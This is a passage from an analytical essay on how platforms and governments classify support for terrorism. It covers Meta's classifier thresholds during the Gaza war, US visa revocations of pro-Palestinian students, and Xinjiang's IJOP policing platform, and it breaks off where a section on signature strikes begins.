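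The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023) confirms part of this. Meta told the Board that it had lowered thresholds for its hate speech, incitement and bullying classifiers for content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. It had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December. The ruling gives no percentages and does not mention a separate setting for Palestinians. It also does not name the classifier for dangerous organizations, so the episode shows how Meta sets thresholds in a crisis but not necessarily how it enforced its policy on those organizations.

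Lowering a threshold reduces false negatives and increases false positives. Suppose users post 100,000 comments, of which 2,000 are hostile, and the scores are calibrated. 1,000 comments score above 80 per cent, and 900 of them are hostile. Another 1,000 score between 40 and 80 per cent, and 600 of them are hostile. A further 1,000 score between 25 and 40 per cent, and 300 of them are hostile. The remaining 200 hostile comments are among the 97,000 with lower scores.

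| Threshold | Comments hidden | False positives | False negatives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 90% |
| 40% | 2,000 | 500 | 500 | 75% |
| 25% | 3,000 | 1,200 | 200 | 60% |

In this example, the last step catches 300 more hostile comments and hides 700 more harmless ones. Under the rule for choosing thresholds, a company that sets its threshold at 80 per cent treats hiding a harmless comment as four times as bad as missing a hostile one, while one that sets it at 25 per cent treats it as a third as bad.

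A Meta spokesperson said that more Palestinian comments broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold to get the same results as elsewhere. That would make the amount of remaining hostile material more equal between regions, and people who receive threats have reason to care about that. But it treats commenters unequally. If the scores are calibrated, a comment that scores 30 per cent is equally likely to be hostile wherever it comes from, yet under the two thresholds Meta would hide it if a Palestinian wrote it in Ramallah and leave it up if an Israeli wrote it in Haifa.

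The scores may not have been calibrated, given what BSR found about Palestinian Arabic. If the classifier scored hostile comments in the dialect too low, a lower threshold would partly correct for this, but if it scored harmless ones too high, even more of them would be wrongly flagged. Meta could have found out which was happening by having Palestinian reviewers check a few hundred comments with scores between 25 and 40 per cent, but it has published no such test. Muslim employees objected on an internal forum, where one wrote that the company's words and actions seemed "completely opposed".

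The hostage ruling involves Meta's policy on dangerous organizations. A user had posted a video of a woman begging for her life as Hamas fighters took her away, and urged people to watch it to understand the attack. Meta automatically removed the video because it matched a banned copy. The policy forbids footage of the moment of a designated attack on visible victims, even when someone shares it to condemn the attackers. By then, the hostages' families were sharing such videos to plead for help. Around 20 October, Meta began allowing these videos from accounts in a programme that guarantees extra human review. It extended the exception to all accounts on 16 November, but only for new posts, and announced the change on 5 December. The Board accepted the original ban as a protection for the hostages but thought Meta should have relaxed it sooner.

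### What a collection of complaints can show

In October 2023 Human Rights Watch asked the public, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for examples of social media companies censoring content about Israel and Palestine. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports. Its researchers excluded reports with too little evidence and those about content that might have incited violence or hatred, which left 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries, mostly in English. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestine.

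The collection is good evidence that Meta repeatedly made certain kinds of mistake. Researchers saw hundreds of cases in which Meta restricted a neutral mention of Hamas, and more than 100 screenshots of removed posts that shared news organizations' videos. Instagram removed a Turkish broadcaster's report of a statement by Gaza's health ministry, presumably because Hamas runs the government there. More than 300 users showed that they could not appeal.

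The Human Rights Watch cases cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar posts Meta left alone or how many removals were correct. The researchers deliberately excluded posts that might have broken the rules, so the final set contains only restrictions they judged to be mistaken. The ratio of 1,049 to one does not measure bias either, because people who support Palestine may have been more likely to see the appeal, trust Human Rights Watch and post about the war. Human Rights Watch warned that its cases did not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship, though it also called the censorship "systemic and global". The cases support "global", but supporting "systemic" requires other evidence, such as BSR's internal data.

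The cases also show that the terrorism rules were only part of the problem. Meta cited its spam rule more often than any other, including for comments that said only "Free Palestine" or "Ceasefire Now", and a better definition of terrorism would not have prevented Meta from applying that rule. A later collection of cases by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh has the same strengths and limits. Clio and the Contemporary's *From Counterterrorism to Content Moderation* (2026) reports that 7amleh's collection contains 3,520 cases from 2021 to 2025, including a Palestinian radio station's report that Hamas's armed wing had claimed responsibility for rocket fire.

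### Automation after January 2025

In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would stop searching automatically for less serious violations and would wait for users to report them. It would keep searching automatically for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. Kaplan estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, which implies a precision of 80 to 90 per cent across all the rules.

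This division is based on the severity of the harm, which makes sense for a recruitment video or a live-streamed murder. But the policy on dangerous organizations also covers uncaptioned photographs and ambiguous jokes, where the harm is small and the context is hard to judge. Setting a separate threshold for these posts, or allowing software only to send them to a moderator, would fit Kaplan's reasoning better than treating everything in the terrorism category alike.

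Meta later reported that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. That figure covers all of Meta's rules, and few people in the United States post in Palestinian Arabic. The Oversight Board had asked for precision and recall for this policy by language or region, because a system that does well on average can do badly on one kind of post. Meta replied that it now measures accuracy for different violations within the policy but does not plan to publish results by language. Counts of restored posts leave out users who never appealed, and BSR noted that these users still had wrongful strikes on their accounts dating from May 2021.

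Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that in March 2026 Meta announced that AI would have more power to judge accounts and handle appeals, and later laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done this work. A spokesman said the new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations. These figures are not specific to terrorism or to any language.

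## US visa screening for support of terrorism

When Meta decides that a post supports a terrorist organization, it can delete the post or suspend the account. The US government can expel the author of such a post if the author is a foreigner. In 2025 it began revoking the visas of foreign students and academics, and arresting some of them, over articles, posts and protests about Israel's war in Gaza. Officials later had to explain under oath, in a lawsuit, how they had chosen these people.

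### The orders and the powers behind them

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14161, which commits the government to ensuring that foreigners in the country do not "advocate for, aid, or support" designated terrorists or "bear hostile attitudes" toward American citizens, culture or institutions. In a second order that month, 14188, on antisemitism, he asked for ways to have universities monitor and report foreign students and staff. In a fact sheet, the White House promised to cancel the visas of "all Hamas sympathizers on college campuses". The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which later sued, quotes all three documents in its *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025).

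The first order does not define "support," which covers a wide range of conduct. Giving Hamas money or services is a crime because the United States has designated it a foreign terrorist organization. Under immigration law, the government can also bar or deport a foreigner for speech that endorses terrorist activity or persuades others to support a terrorist organization.

Two other powers require no link to terrorism. The Secretary of State can make a foreigner deportable if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person's presence would have serious consequences for foreign policy. Lawful statements and associations are normally exempt, but the Secretary can override the exemption by personally determining that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. The government could identify only four uses of this power before 2025, all in the 1990s and none over speech in the United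 States. The Secretary can also revoke a visa "at any time, in his discretion".

### Catch and Revoke

Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced "Catch and Revoke" to American embassies in a cable of 28 February 2025. In it, he told consular officers to monitor visa holders' conduct and generally to revoke the visas of those they caught misusing them. The instruction was not limited to speech or terrorism.

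A few days later, unnamed senior officials described a more ambitious programme in Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students*. It would include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts for sympathy with terrorists after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. A student could lose their visa over a post that seemed to endorse the attack and looked "pro-Hamas".

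In March 2025, a cable to officers reviewing student visa applications listed public approval of a terrorist organization as "derogatory information" and said it might be evident in conduct hostile to American citizens or culture. This makes dislike of the United States a proxy for supporting terrorism, although many people who dislike the United States also dislike terrorism. A June cable extended the search to an applicant's entire online presence. If an account was private, officers were to consider whether the applicant was being evasive, so missing data could also count against a student. If an officer found support for terrorists that did not meet the terrorism provisions, the cable recommended considering the foreign policy provision.

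### From 5,000 names to a few dozen referrals

The July 2025 trial in AAUP v. Rubio dealt with a separate operation by Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), part of the immigration enforcement agency ICE. The parties in a second case, Stanford Daily v. Rubio, later agreed on the main facts, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California included in its *Memorandum of Decision* (2026).

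In early March 2025 the leaders of Homeland Security Investigations told Peter Hatch, the head of its Office of Intelligence, to produce reports on student protesters. The office normally studied criminal networks, and Hatch could not recall an earlier request to review protest activity. It received more than 5,000 names. At least three quarters of them came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles students, academics and organizations it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Hatch did not know how Canary Mission chose the people it profiled. His superiors gave the office other names, including some from the Zionist group Betar.

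The list was too long for one unit, so Hatch assembled a "Tiger Team" of analysts from across the office. They wrote reports only on noncitizen students and academics whom they could identify and who had attended a protest. They searched public sources about these people, and Hatch told them to look for statements or activities in support of Hamas. Nobody gave Hatch a definition of supporting a terrorist organization. Hatch testified that analysts look for indicators, such as donations or statements in favour of a terrorist leader, and do not judge whether these amount to support.

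The analysts put their findings into a "report of analysis" on each person. According to the American Association of University Professors, which cites Hatch's testimony, the analysts checked facts but not characterisations. If Canary Mission claimed that a student had written an antisemitic article, they would confirm that the student had written it but would not decide whether it was antisemitic.

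Andre Watson, who ran HSI's National Security Division, then signed letters referring people to the State Department. He checked that each report was complete and readable, and had approved every referral that reached him. The letters accused people of antisemitic activities, but Watson testified that he did not make that determination and did not know how HSI made it.

At the State Department, John Armstrong's Bureau of Consular Affairs reviewed the letter and the report. The bureau could revoke a visa itself, but only Rubio could decide to deport someone under the foreign policy power. Armstrong recalled sending Rubio 15 to 20 memos about protesters and antisemitism, and said Rubio had agreed with almost all of them. The process could take only days. HSI issued its report on Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate student and permanent resident, on 6 March. Watson referred the case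 on 7 March, Rubio decided it on 8 March, and agents arrested Khalil that evening.

| Stage | People | Share of the names |
|---|---|---|
| Names received | More than 5,000 | 100% |
| Reports of analysis | About 100 to 200 | 2–4% |
| Referrals to the State Department | About 10 to 50 | 0.2–1% |

The process dropped at least 99 per cent of names, but the exclusions that Hatch described concerned nationality, occupation, identity and attendance at a protest, none of which shows whether someone supports terrorism. The later stages dropped a smaller share. The judge in AAUP v. Rubio found that officials almost always approved the names that analysts sent up, although the parties agreed that 25 to 30 per cent of referrals of visa holders led to no action.

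Armstrong had received no guidance on what counts as antisemitism and relied on what he called a common understanding, although the State Department has a published definition, which excludes criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country. He said that calls to limit military aid to Israel and the slogan "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free" could count against a visa holder, but that one statement alone would probably not decide a case.

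### Rümeysa Öztürk's article

Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University in Massachusetts, co-wrote an article for the student newspaper in March 2024. It criticised the university for rejecting student senate resolutions that urged it, among other things, to recognise a genocide in Gaza and divest from Israeli companies.

In February 2025 Canary Mission published a post that accused Öztürk of anti-Israel activism in March 2024 and of backing the movement to boycott Israel. HSI attached this description and the article to its report of 17 March 2025, which noted no criminal history. It also attached a news story about Tufts suspending another group, Students for Justice in Palestine, over signs that showed weapons and called for a student intifada. The analysts could not find pictures of the signs.

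The only connection between Öztürk and the suspended group was a sentence in the article announcing that Graduate Students for Palestine, to which she belonged, was joining that group and two others in rejecting the university's response. Tufts did not suspend the group until later. Watson nevertheless concluded in the referral letter of 21 March that her activities and "associations" might create a hostile environment for Jewish students and indicate support for a designated terrorist organization.

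Stuart Wilson, a senior visa official, examined that claim the same day and found no evidence for it. Wilson wrote that HSI had not shown any antisemitic activity by Öztürk, any public statement supporting a terrorist organization, or any part in the conduct that led to the suspension. The information did not make her ineligible for a visa. Wilson still recommended revoking her visa under the discretionary power, without telling her, and Armstrong approved the recommendation that day. Armstrong later testified that the "key things" were her protests against Tufts's relationship with Israel and her co-authorship of the article.

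On 25 March officers arrested Öztürk outside her home and took her to a detention centre in Louisiana. A government spokesperson said her article glorified and supported terrorists. A federal court ordered her release on 9 May, but the government kept trying to deport her until April 2026, when she decided to return to Turkey and both sides asked to end the proceedings.

Öztürk was a false positive under the law against endorsing terrorism, according to the State Department's assessment. Wilson's review caught the mistake, but this did not matter because the discretionary power to revoke visas does not require the visa holder to have supported anything. If officials may revoke a visa for any reason, no fact about the student can show that they misapplied the rule.

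### Canary Mission's list as a set of labels

Canary Mission's profiles worked much as labels do in a training set, although Hatch's team did not train a model. Canary Mission, a private group, had selected thousands of people and marked them as promoters of hatred by its own criteria. The analysts began with these people, and in their reports they passed on some of the group's descriptions to officials who had to decide what each person had done.

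The selection also limited what the government could find. Canary Mission covers hostility to Israel, Jews and the United States, mainly on North American campuses, so a foreign student who raised money for a Mexican cartel on the terrorist list would be unlikely to appear. A different group's list would have produced different suspects from the same students. If two students write the same article but only one has a profile, that student may get a report while the other goes unexamined. A model later trained on the government's decisions, with everyone who had no report treated as a negative example, would partly learn to predict whom Canary Mission profiles.

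The HSI report, the referral letter and Rubio's decision all accused Badar Khan Suri, an Indian researcher at Georgetown University, of spreading Hamas propaganda, but their agreement adds little support because each document relied on the one before. In March 2025 Armstrong told Rubio that the department had found no further public information about antisemitic conduct by Khan Suri. Rubio's decision expressly deferred to HSI's assessment, which also cited a family connection to Hamas leadership.

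A partisan source can still be accurate, and Öztürk did write the article. The trial judge also accepted that HSI follows up anonymous tips in other investigations. But when a tip alleges a payment to Hamas, investigators can confirm or rule out the payment. With the protesters, the doubt was usually about whether their speech amounted to support for terrorism, and the analysts were not asked to decide that.

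### What is known about the AI

The court's findings of fact describe people compiling the reports, signing the referrals and making the decisions, and do not mention an AI tool. The claim that the State Department used AI comes mainly from officials who spoke to Axios as the programme began, before there were results. The officials also said they had checked the records of 100,000 people in a student visa database for past revocations that followed an arrest or suspension, which is a much simpler task than judging what a post means.

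The government may have revoked visas through routes other than the one examined at trial. In late March 2025 Rubio said most of the first 300 or so revocations were related to pro-Palestinian protests, but Watson recalled making fewer than 50 referrals by June. If both were right, most protest-related revocations began elsewhere, perhaps with consular officers, another agency or an AI review. But Rubio may have been speaking imprecisely.

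The United Auto Workers and two other unions, representing communications workers and teachers, are suing the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security in New York over the surveillance. In their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the unions allege that the government uses automated tools and AI to search foreigners' online activity for views it dislikes, including hostility to American culture and making light of the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. They allege that the programme monitors millions of people and that union members have deleted accounts and avoided union activity out of fear. The unions want the court to stop the programme and forbid the government to use the posts it has collected.

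Neither Axios's sources nor the trial findings identify the software, so "AI-assisted" could refer to a keyword search or to a language model that reads each post. The instructions or examples that defined "pro-Hamas" are also unknown, as are the languages the tool could handle, the threshold for human review and the error rate. There is no evidence that the tool flagged Öztürk, Khalil or anyone else whose case came up at trial.

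The missing error rate matters because endorsements of terrorism are probably rare. Suppose a tool scans 50,000 students' accounts, 50 of which endorse terrorism in the statutory sense. If it flags all 50 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, about 500 students will be wrongly flagged, and only 9 per cent of all flags will be correct. An official who counted calls for an arms embargo on Israel as support for terrorism might regard many of those 500 as correctly flagged.

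### The government's arguments

One official told Axios that it would be negligent to ignore public information when AI tools could help examine it. Rubio argued that the government would refuse a visa to someone who planned to attend pro-Hamas events, so it should be able to revoke the visa if it learns of such plans later. Officials also pointed to the occupation of buildings and the harassment of Jewish students.

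A consular officer can refuse a visa without proof of a crime, because applicants have to satisfy the officer that they qualify, and doubt counts against them. Rubio's argument extends that burden to people who already live in the country. The State Department's manual likewise lets officials revoke a visa when they only suspect that someone is ineligible, or when another agency supplies "derogatory information". An applicant wrongly refused a visa may lose a university place, but someone whose visa is wrongly revoked can be arrested and detained for weeks. If the evidence required should rise with the harm a mistake would do, revoking a visa should take stronger evidence than refusing one.

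The reports made public also contained little evidence of disruptive conduct. The trial examined five people in detail, and according to the American Association of University Professors, only the report on Yunseo Chung, a permanent resident, mentioned criminal charges connected with a protest.

Armstrong denied that the State Department had an "ideological deportation policy" or revoked visas for protected speech, and Watson denied that the government targeted people solely for protesting. In the Stanford case, government lawyers argued that the plaintiffs faced no substantial risk of enforcement. They also argued that free speech claims must depend on what each foreigner said, and that the revocation power has many legitimate uses.

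Both sides can cite older Supreme Court decisions. In 1945 the court held that foreigners living in the United States have freedom of speech, but in 1952 it allowed the government to deport them for past membership in the Communist Party.

### The rulings and the appeals

On 30 September 2025 Judge William Young ruled for the professors in AAUP v. Rubio. He found no written deportation policy, but concluded that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had targeted a few people to frighten others into silence. He held that this violated the First Amendment and the law on how agencies make decisions. Young accepted that the junior officials meant well, but found almost no sign that anyone had seriously questioned whether political speech could count as support for terrorism. He wrote that they had treated "Hamas sympathizers" as "a self-interpreting term".

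Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside on 22 January 2026, as the Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* explains. Young also imposed a "sanction" that would let members of the plaintiff associations quickly challenge changes to their immigration status, but an appeals court suspended it. On 22 January, the court also released the reports, referral letters and memos on the five people. The Knight Institute, whose lawyers represent the professors, has catalogued these documents.

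Stanford University's student newspaper and an anonymous former student, Jane Doe, challenged the two powers. Doe, who had a Canary Mission profile, had stopped attending protests, closed her main social media account and limited her public support for Palestinians to a pair of watermelon earrings that she could easily take off. On 28 August 2026 Judge Noël Wise held that the foreign policy and revocation powers violate the First Amendment when the government uses them against protected speech. The government had conceded that such use restricts speech based on viewpoint, and Wise found that it had not shown that the restriction was narrow enough.

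Wise also found both powers too vague when applied to speech. The manual did not define "derogatory", and Rubio had said only that he would not revoke a visa over complaints about paper straws. After Kirk's murder in September 2025, the State Department revoked visas over posts that celebrated his death or called him a racist. In May 2026 a government lawyer suggested that commenting on a peace deal under negotiation abroad might also qualify. The range of punishable opinions had widened well beyond opinions about Hamas, though Congress had not changed either provision.

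The ruling is a declaration without an injunction. A statute allows only the Supreme Court to block the deportation provision, and Wise considered an order against visa revocations unnecessary for now.

The government has appealed Young's decision. In their *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026), the American Association of University Professors and its fellow plaintiffs ask the First Circuit appeals court to uphold the declaration and add an injunction. They do not defend the sanction, which they had never requested. According to the Knight Institute, both sides have finished their written arguments and are waiting for a hearing date. Khalil is appealing to the Fifth Circuit against deportation. The government is also trying to revive its case against Mohsen Mahdawi, a Columbia student whom agents arrested after he completed his citizenship test.

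## Xinjiang's policing platform and its signs of extremism

Officials in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live, had detailed lists of signs of extremism, whereas the American officials who screened visa holders had no definition of supporting terrorism. From about 2016, the Xinjiang officials also had a police computer system that picked out people for them to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps.

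### Terrorism and extremism in Chinese law

China's 2015 Counterterrorism Law defines terrorism as "propositions" and actions that create social panic, endanger public safety, attack people or property, or coerce state bodies or international organisations. The methods include violence, destruction and intimidation, and the purpose may be political, ideological or "other". This translation comes from the UN human rights office's assessment of Xinjiang (OHCHR, 2022).

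Unlike Security Council Resolution 1566 and Ben Saul's model definition, the Chinese law does not require hostage-taking or an intent to kill or seriously injure. Its list of terrorist activities includes disrupting social order and illegally keeping articles that advocate terrorism. In 2018 China's highest court, its chief prosecutors and two ministries issued guidance on some of the offences, but OHCHR found that the guidance left the scope of "extremism" unclear.

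Xinjiang's 2017 regulation on "de-extremification" defines extremism fairly narrowly, as using distorted religious teachings or other means to incite hatred or discrimination and advocate violence. It also prohibits "extremification", which includes speech and actions "under the influence of extremism" that interfere with normal life. The regulation lists 15 main expressions of extremification, including several that don't involve advocating violence, such as refusing radio and television, growing an irregular beard, choosing certain names and undermining family planning policy.

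Local authorities had been handing out a longer list, of 75 signs, since December 2014. The signs include being a young or middle-aged man with a big beard, suddenly giving up drinking and smoking, and resisting football and singing competitions. Police could defend some of these as clues, though a man may stop drinking because he has joined a violent religious movement, become more devout, or been advised to by his doctor. When the regional government banned the 15 expressions outright, it made proxies for extremism part of the definition.

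The government says that courts punish serious cases and that people in minor cases receive education instead. The camps, which it calls vocational education and training centres, were for the minor cases. Police could send people there for conduct not serious enough to be a crime, prosecutors could offer a place instead of punishment, and courts could order a stay after a prison sentence. OHCHR found that the rules often classed the same conduct as both serious and minor. The regional rules did not authorise the centres until October 2018, about 18 months after the wave of referrals began.

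### The platform and its tasks

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) collects data about people in Xinjiang and alerts officials to those it flags as suspicious. A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform, and the police manage it. In March 2016 CETC announced a contract for a system that would gather information on citizens' everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism.

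Machines collect much of the platform's data. Checkpoints scan identity cards and faces, and some secretly record the identifying numbers of passing phones. Petrol stations log number plates and drivers' identity cards. The platform also draws on electricity readings, parcel deliveries, street cameras and devices that detect phones and computers over wifi. Officials who visit people's homes add details such as height, blood type, car colour and religious status. The platform links all of this to each person's national identity number.

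When the platform flags someone, it sends a task to an app on an official's phone. If a household has used an unusual amount of electricity, for example, the official receives the dates and the meter reading and goes to ask why. The app offers a menu of explanations, including new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, and no explanation. The official picks one and decides whether the police should investigate further. For checkpoints, the app's code provides for instructions to collect information from a person, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately.

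The app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks. Officials from ethnic minorities had particular reason to worry about their performance because, in the same campaign, the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal.

### What the app's code showed

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and later engaged Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. They read the source code of a version from November 2017 and recreated many of its screens. Someone who knew the app recognised the screenshots. They had no password and did not connect to the police servers. The work is therefore good evidence of what officials were instructed to do through the app, but only indirect evidence of how the central system selected its targets, and it does not show how many people the system flagged.

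The code contained a menu of 36 "person types" for special attention, the last of which was "other". Some had an obvious connection to security, such as relatives of people who had blown themselves up, or people who knew welding and how to make explosives. Others were religious, including unofficial imams, people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Many had nothing to do with either, including people who seldom used the front door, people who had stopped using a smartphone, and people who wouldn't take part in activities that the Party organised.

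The app also asked officials to record whether people used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, Skype and many virtual private networks, which can bypass censorship. Using these tools was not a crime for individuals under Chinese law. People could also come under suspicion because of their relatives, so an official might have to question someone because a family member had opened a new phone account. The word "terrorism" appeared in only one feedback form, for a crackdown on forbidden phone content. Human Rights Watch concluded that countering real terrorism was not a central goal of the system.

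Much of what Human Rights Watch found looked like simple "if a, then b" rules, although CETC had advertised prediction from big data.

| Flag | What triggers it | Written rule or learned pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong driver | Someone other than the registered owner buys fuel for a car | Written rule |
| Relative abroad too long | A relative has been away for 30 days, six months or a year | Written rule, judging by the fixed periods |
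| "Off-grid" | The system loses track of a phone, identity card or car | Unknown, though a simple rule would be enough |
| Unusual electricity use | Consumption differs from what the system treats as normal | Unknown |
| Forbidden phone content | Unknown | Unknown |
| Checkpoint match | An identity card, phone or face matches a person of interest | List search, sometimes with learned face recognition |
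| Person type, such as "unofficial imam" | An official chooses it from the menu | Written list that a person applies |

The electricity flag is the most likely to involve a learned pattern. Researchers connected with CETC and a Xinjiang police unit published an article on using people's electricity consumption to predict how much of a threat they pose. The article shows that the builders were interested in such methods, but not that the platform used them.

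A written rule requires no labelled examples, so the authorities could flag people who avoided using the front door without checking whether they were more violent than other people. OHCHR found no sign of evidence linking the official indicators of extremism to terrorism.

### The Aksu list

The app could not show whom the authorities had detained. In August 2020 Radio Free Asia gave Human Rights Watch a spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees", which an anonymous source in Xinjiang had supplied in late 2018. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), the list names more than 2,000 people from part of Aksu prefecture, about half of them women, whom officials detained between mid-2016 and late 2018. Each entry gives the batch in which the platform picked the person out and a reason, usually in a sentence or two.

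The list is probably genuine. Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 people on it as close relatives, and two experts on Xinjiang judged the document authentic.

One man was on the list because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. A woman was listed because she had visited the city of Kashgar once and stayed overnight in Hotan once, both in 2013. Other recorded reasons include repeatedly switching off a phone, using a file-sharing app called Zapya, having "unstable thoughts", and failing to pay rent on land. Some people were listed as untrustworthy because they were born after 1980.

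The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 per cent of the detentions, or just over 200 people. They did not allege that any of these people had committed, plotted, supported or incited violence. Roughly 40 of them had allegedly downloaded or shared terrorist or extremist material. The other 160 or so were related to someone who had, or to someone detained for terrorism or extremism. The entries do not describe the material, which could have been anything from a bomb-making video to a sermon.

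Human Rights Watch gives no count of violent offences in the other 90 per cent, which includes some people with criminal records. It judges that the platform flagged the vast majority of the people on the list for lawful, non-violent behaviour. The list covers only people who ended up in detention, so it can't show how many flags officials dismissed. Similar reasons appear outside Aksu. The Karakax list, another leaked document that OHCHR considers very likely authentic, covers 311 people from a different part of Xinjiang. Its reasons include wearing a veil, having too many children, and applying for a passport but not leaving the country.

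Some detentions had little to do with any of the official signs of extremism. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that officials at first arrested people who had spread terrorist videos, taken part in riots or given money to a Uyghur militant group. Later, to fill quotas, they arrested drunks, lazy people and people who argued with neighbours, and accused them of extremism. A model trained on these arrests might treat heavy drinking as a sign of extremism, although the official list of 75 signs includes giving up alcohol.

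The official also described errors in the other direction. Officials had too many tasks to do properly, so they would ask someone who had gone "off-grid" whether they had just been working in the fields and record a yes without checking, even though a real plotter could have lied.

### From four phone calls to a camp

Human Rights Watch traced the case of one woman on the Aksu list, whom it calls Ms. T. In March 2017 she received four calls from a foreign number, which was legal. The platform logged their length to the second and flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". Police then questioned her, asking specifically about her sister, who lived abroad. Officials sent Ms. T to a camp, and the list gives the flag as the reason for her detention.

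When Human Rights Watch rang the number, the sister answered. She had heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was now working in a factory and was allowed home only at weekends. The sister believed the work was forced, because Ms. T had been training for a different career.

The phone data were correct, but the inference from them was very weak. Some Uyghurs had joined armed groups in Syria and Afghanistan, so a foreign call could in principle have come from a militant. An investigator could have ruled that out by finding out who was calling. The police's questions about the sister suggest that they already knew who it was, but they detained Ms. T anyway.

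Other families responded by cutting contact. One man told OHCHR that his wife, his children and more than 30 other relatives in Xinjiang had changed their numbers or refused his calls for fear of reprisals. Cutting contact was also risky, because the app treated giving up a smartphone as suspicious and prompted officials to investigate relatives of people with new phone numbers.

### Beijing's account and the UN assessment

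The Chinese government describes these measures as a successful response to terrorism. In a 2019 policy paper it reported thousands of attacks in Xinjiang between 1990 and 2016. Outsiders can't verify that total, but some serious attacks did happen, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. The government said it had broken up 1,588 violent gangs and arrested 12,995 terrorists since 2014, and it later reported no terrorist incidents since 2016. It compared the centres to schools, said people could leave whenever they liked, and announced in December 2019 that all trainees had graduated.

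The government's figures do not support its claim that its technology targets criminals "with precision". If the camps held a million people, including all 12,995 arrested terrorists, the terrorists would have made up 1.3 per cent of the detainees. The absence of attacks is not evidence of precision either, because locking up a large part of the population might prevent some attacks however badly the police chose whom to detain.

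OHCHR interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in facilities there. None of the former detainees had been free to leave. They had generally been held for two to 18 months, and some recalled being told that officials had a quota to fill. OHCHR concluded that China had arbitrarily detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a large scale, at least between 2017 and 2019, and that this might amount to crimes against humanity. It traced the abuses to the vague laws and found that those laws remained in place even if the centres had closed. It also noted signs that the authorities were now sending more people to prison, and for longer.

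China had tried to stop publication. In a letter quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*, it warned that the assessment would "intensify politicisation" and harm the office's cooperation with governments.

### Whether the platform is still running

Public evidence is inconclusive on whether the police still use the IJOP. Its uses were expanding in 2018 and 2019, when officials used its data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose Uyghurs they considered politically reliable for factory work elsewhere in China. A purchasing document from January 2020 shows that CETC also built an IJOP in the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims, for about $43 million.

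More recent purchases suggest that this kind of policing has continued. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, used government and company records to trace surveillance equipment in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Police bureaus were the main buyers, and they were buying AI tools for biometric identification. The executive summary mentions "predictive policing platforms" but does not name the IJOP.

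The Xinjiang records in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) run to April 2025. Terms from across the four regions include "Untrustworthy Persons" and "Persons Who Went Abroad and Did Not Return", which closely resemble categories in the app and the Aksu list. The police could have kept these categories while replacing the software, and a purchase order does not prove that anyone uses the product.

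### What would count as a mistake

The main objection to Xinjiang's platform is that the regulation behind it treats harmless traits as signs of extremism. The platform is also often inaccurate, but greater accuracy would not fix this problem. If a faulty meter makes a family's electricity use look suspicious, an official can check the meter and clear them. No check can clear a man with an irregular beard, because he is a true positive under the regulation, even though he is a false positive under Saul's definition. A camera that recognised beards more reliably would improve the platform by the regulation's standard and send more harmless men to the camps.

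Other grounds for detention were almost impossible to prove wrong. Officials sent one man on the Aksu list to a camp because they could not eliminate their suspicion of him. Doubt protects a person under the law of war, but here it was the reason for detention. An official who detains everyone with a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous is treating a missed terrorist as 99 times as bad as a wrongful detention.

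Where police had a quota for detainees, they had to adjust the standard of suspicion to meet it. For example, if they had to detain 50 people from a village as extremists but suspected only ten, they would have to lower the threshold until another 40 qualified.

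## Signature strikes: inferring combatant status from behaviour

Unlike the police in Xinjiang, who knew the names of the people they flagged, the attacker in a signature strike does not know who the targets are and kills them because their behaviour or surroundings fit a pattern associated with fighters. A personality strike targets a known individual, as in the 2011 drone attack in Yemen that killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born al-Qaida preacher.

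Soldiers in war rarely know the names of the people they attack, and they don't need to, because uniforms show who is a combatant. The armed groups that the United States fought in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia did not reliably wear uniforms, so analysts watching drone video looked for other signs, such as a convoy of armed men or visits to a particular compound. They used these signs as proxies for combatant status, but civilians also travel in convoys and visit compounds.

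### Changing American rules

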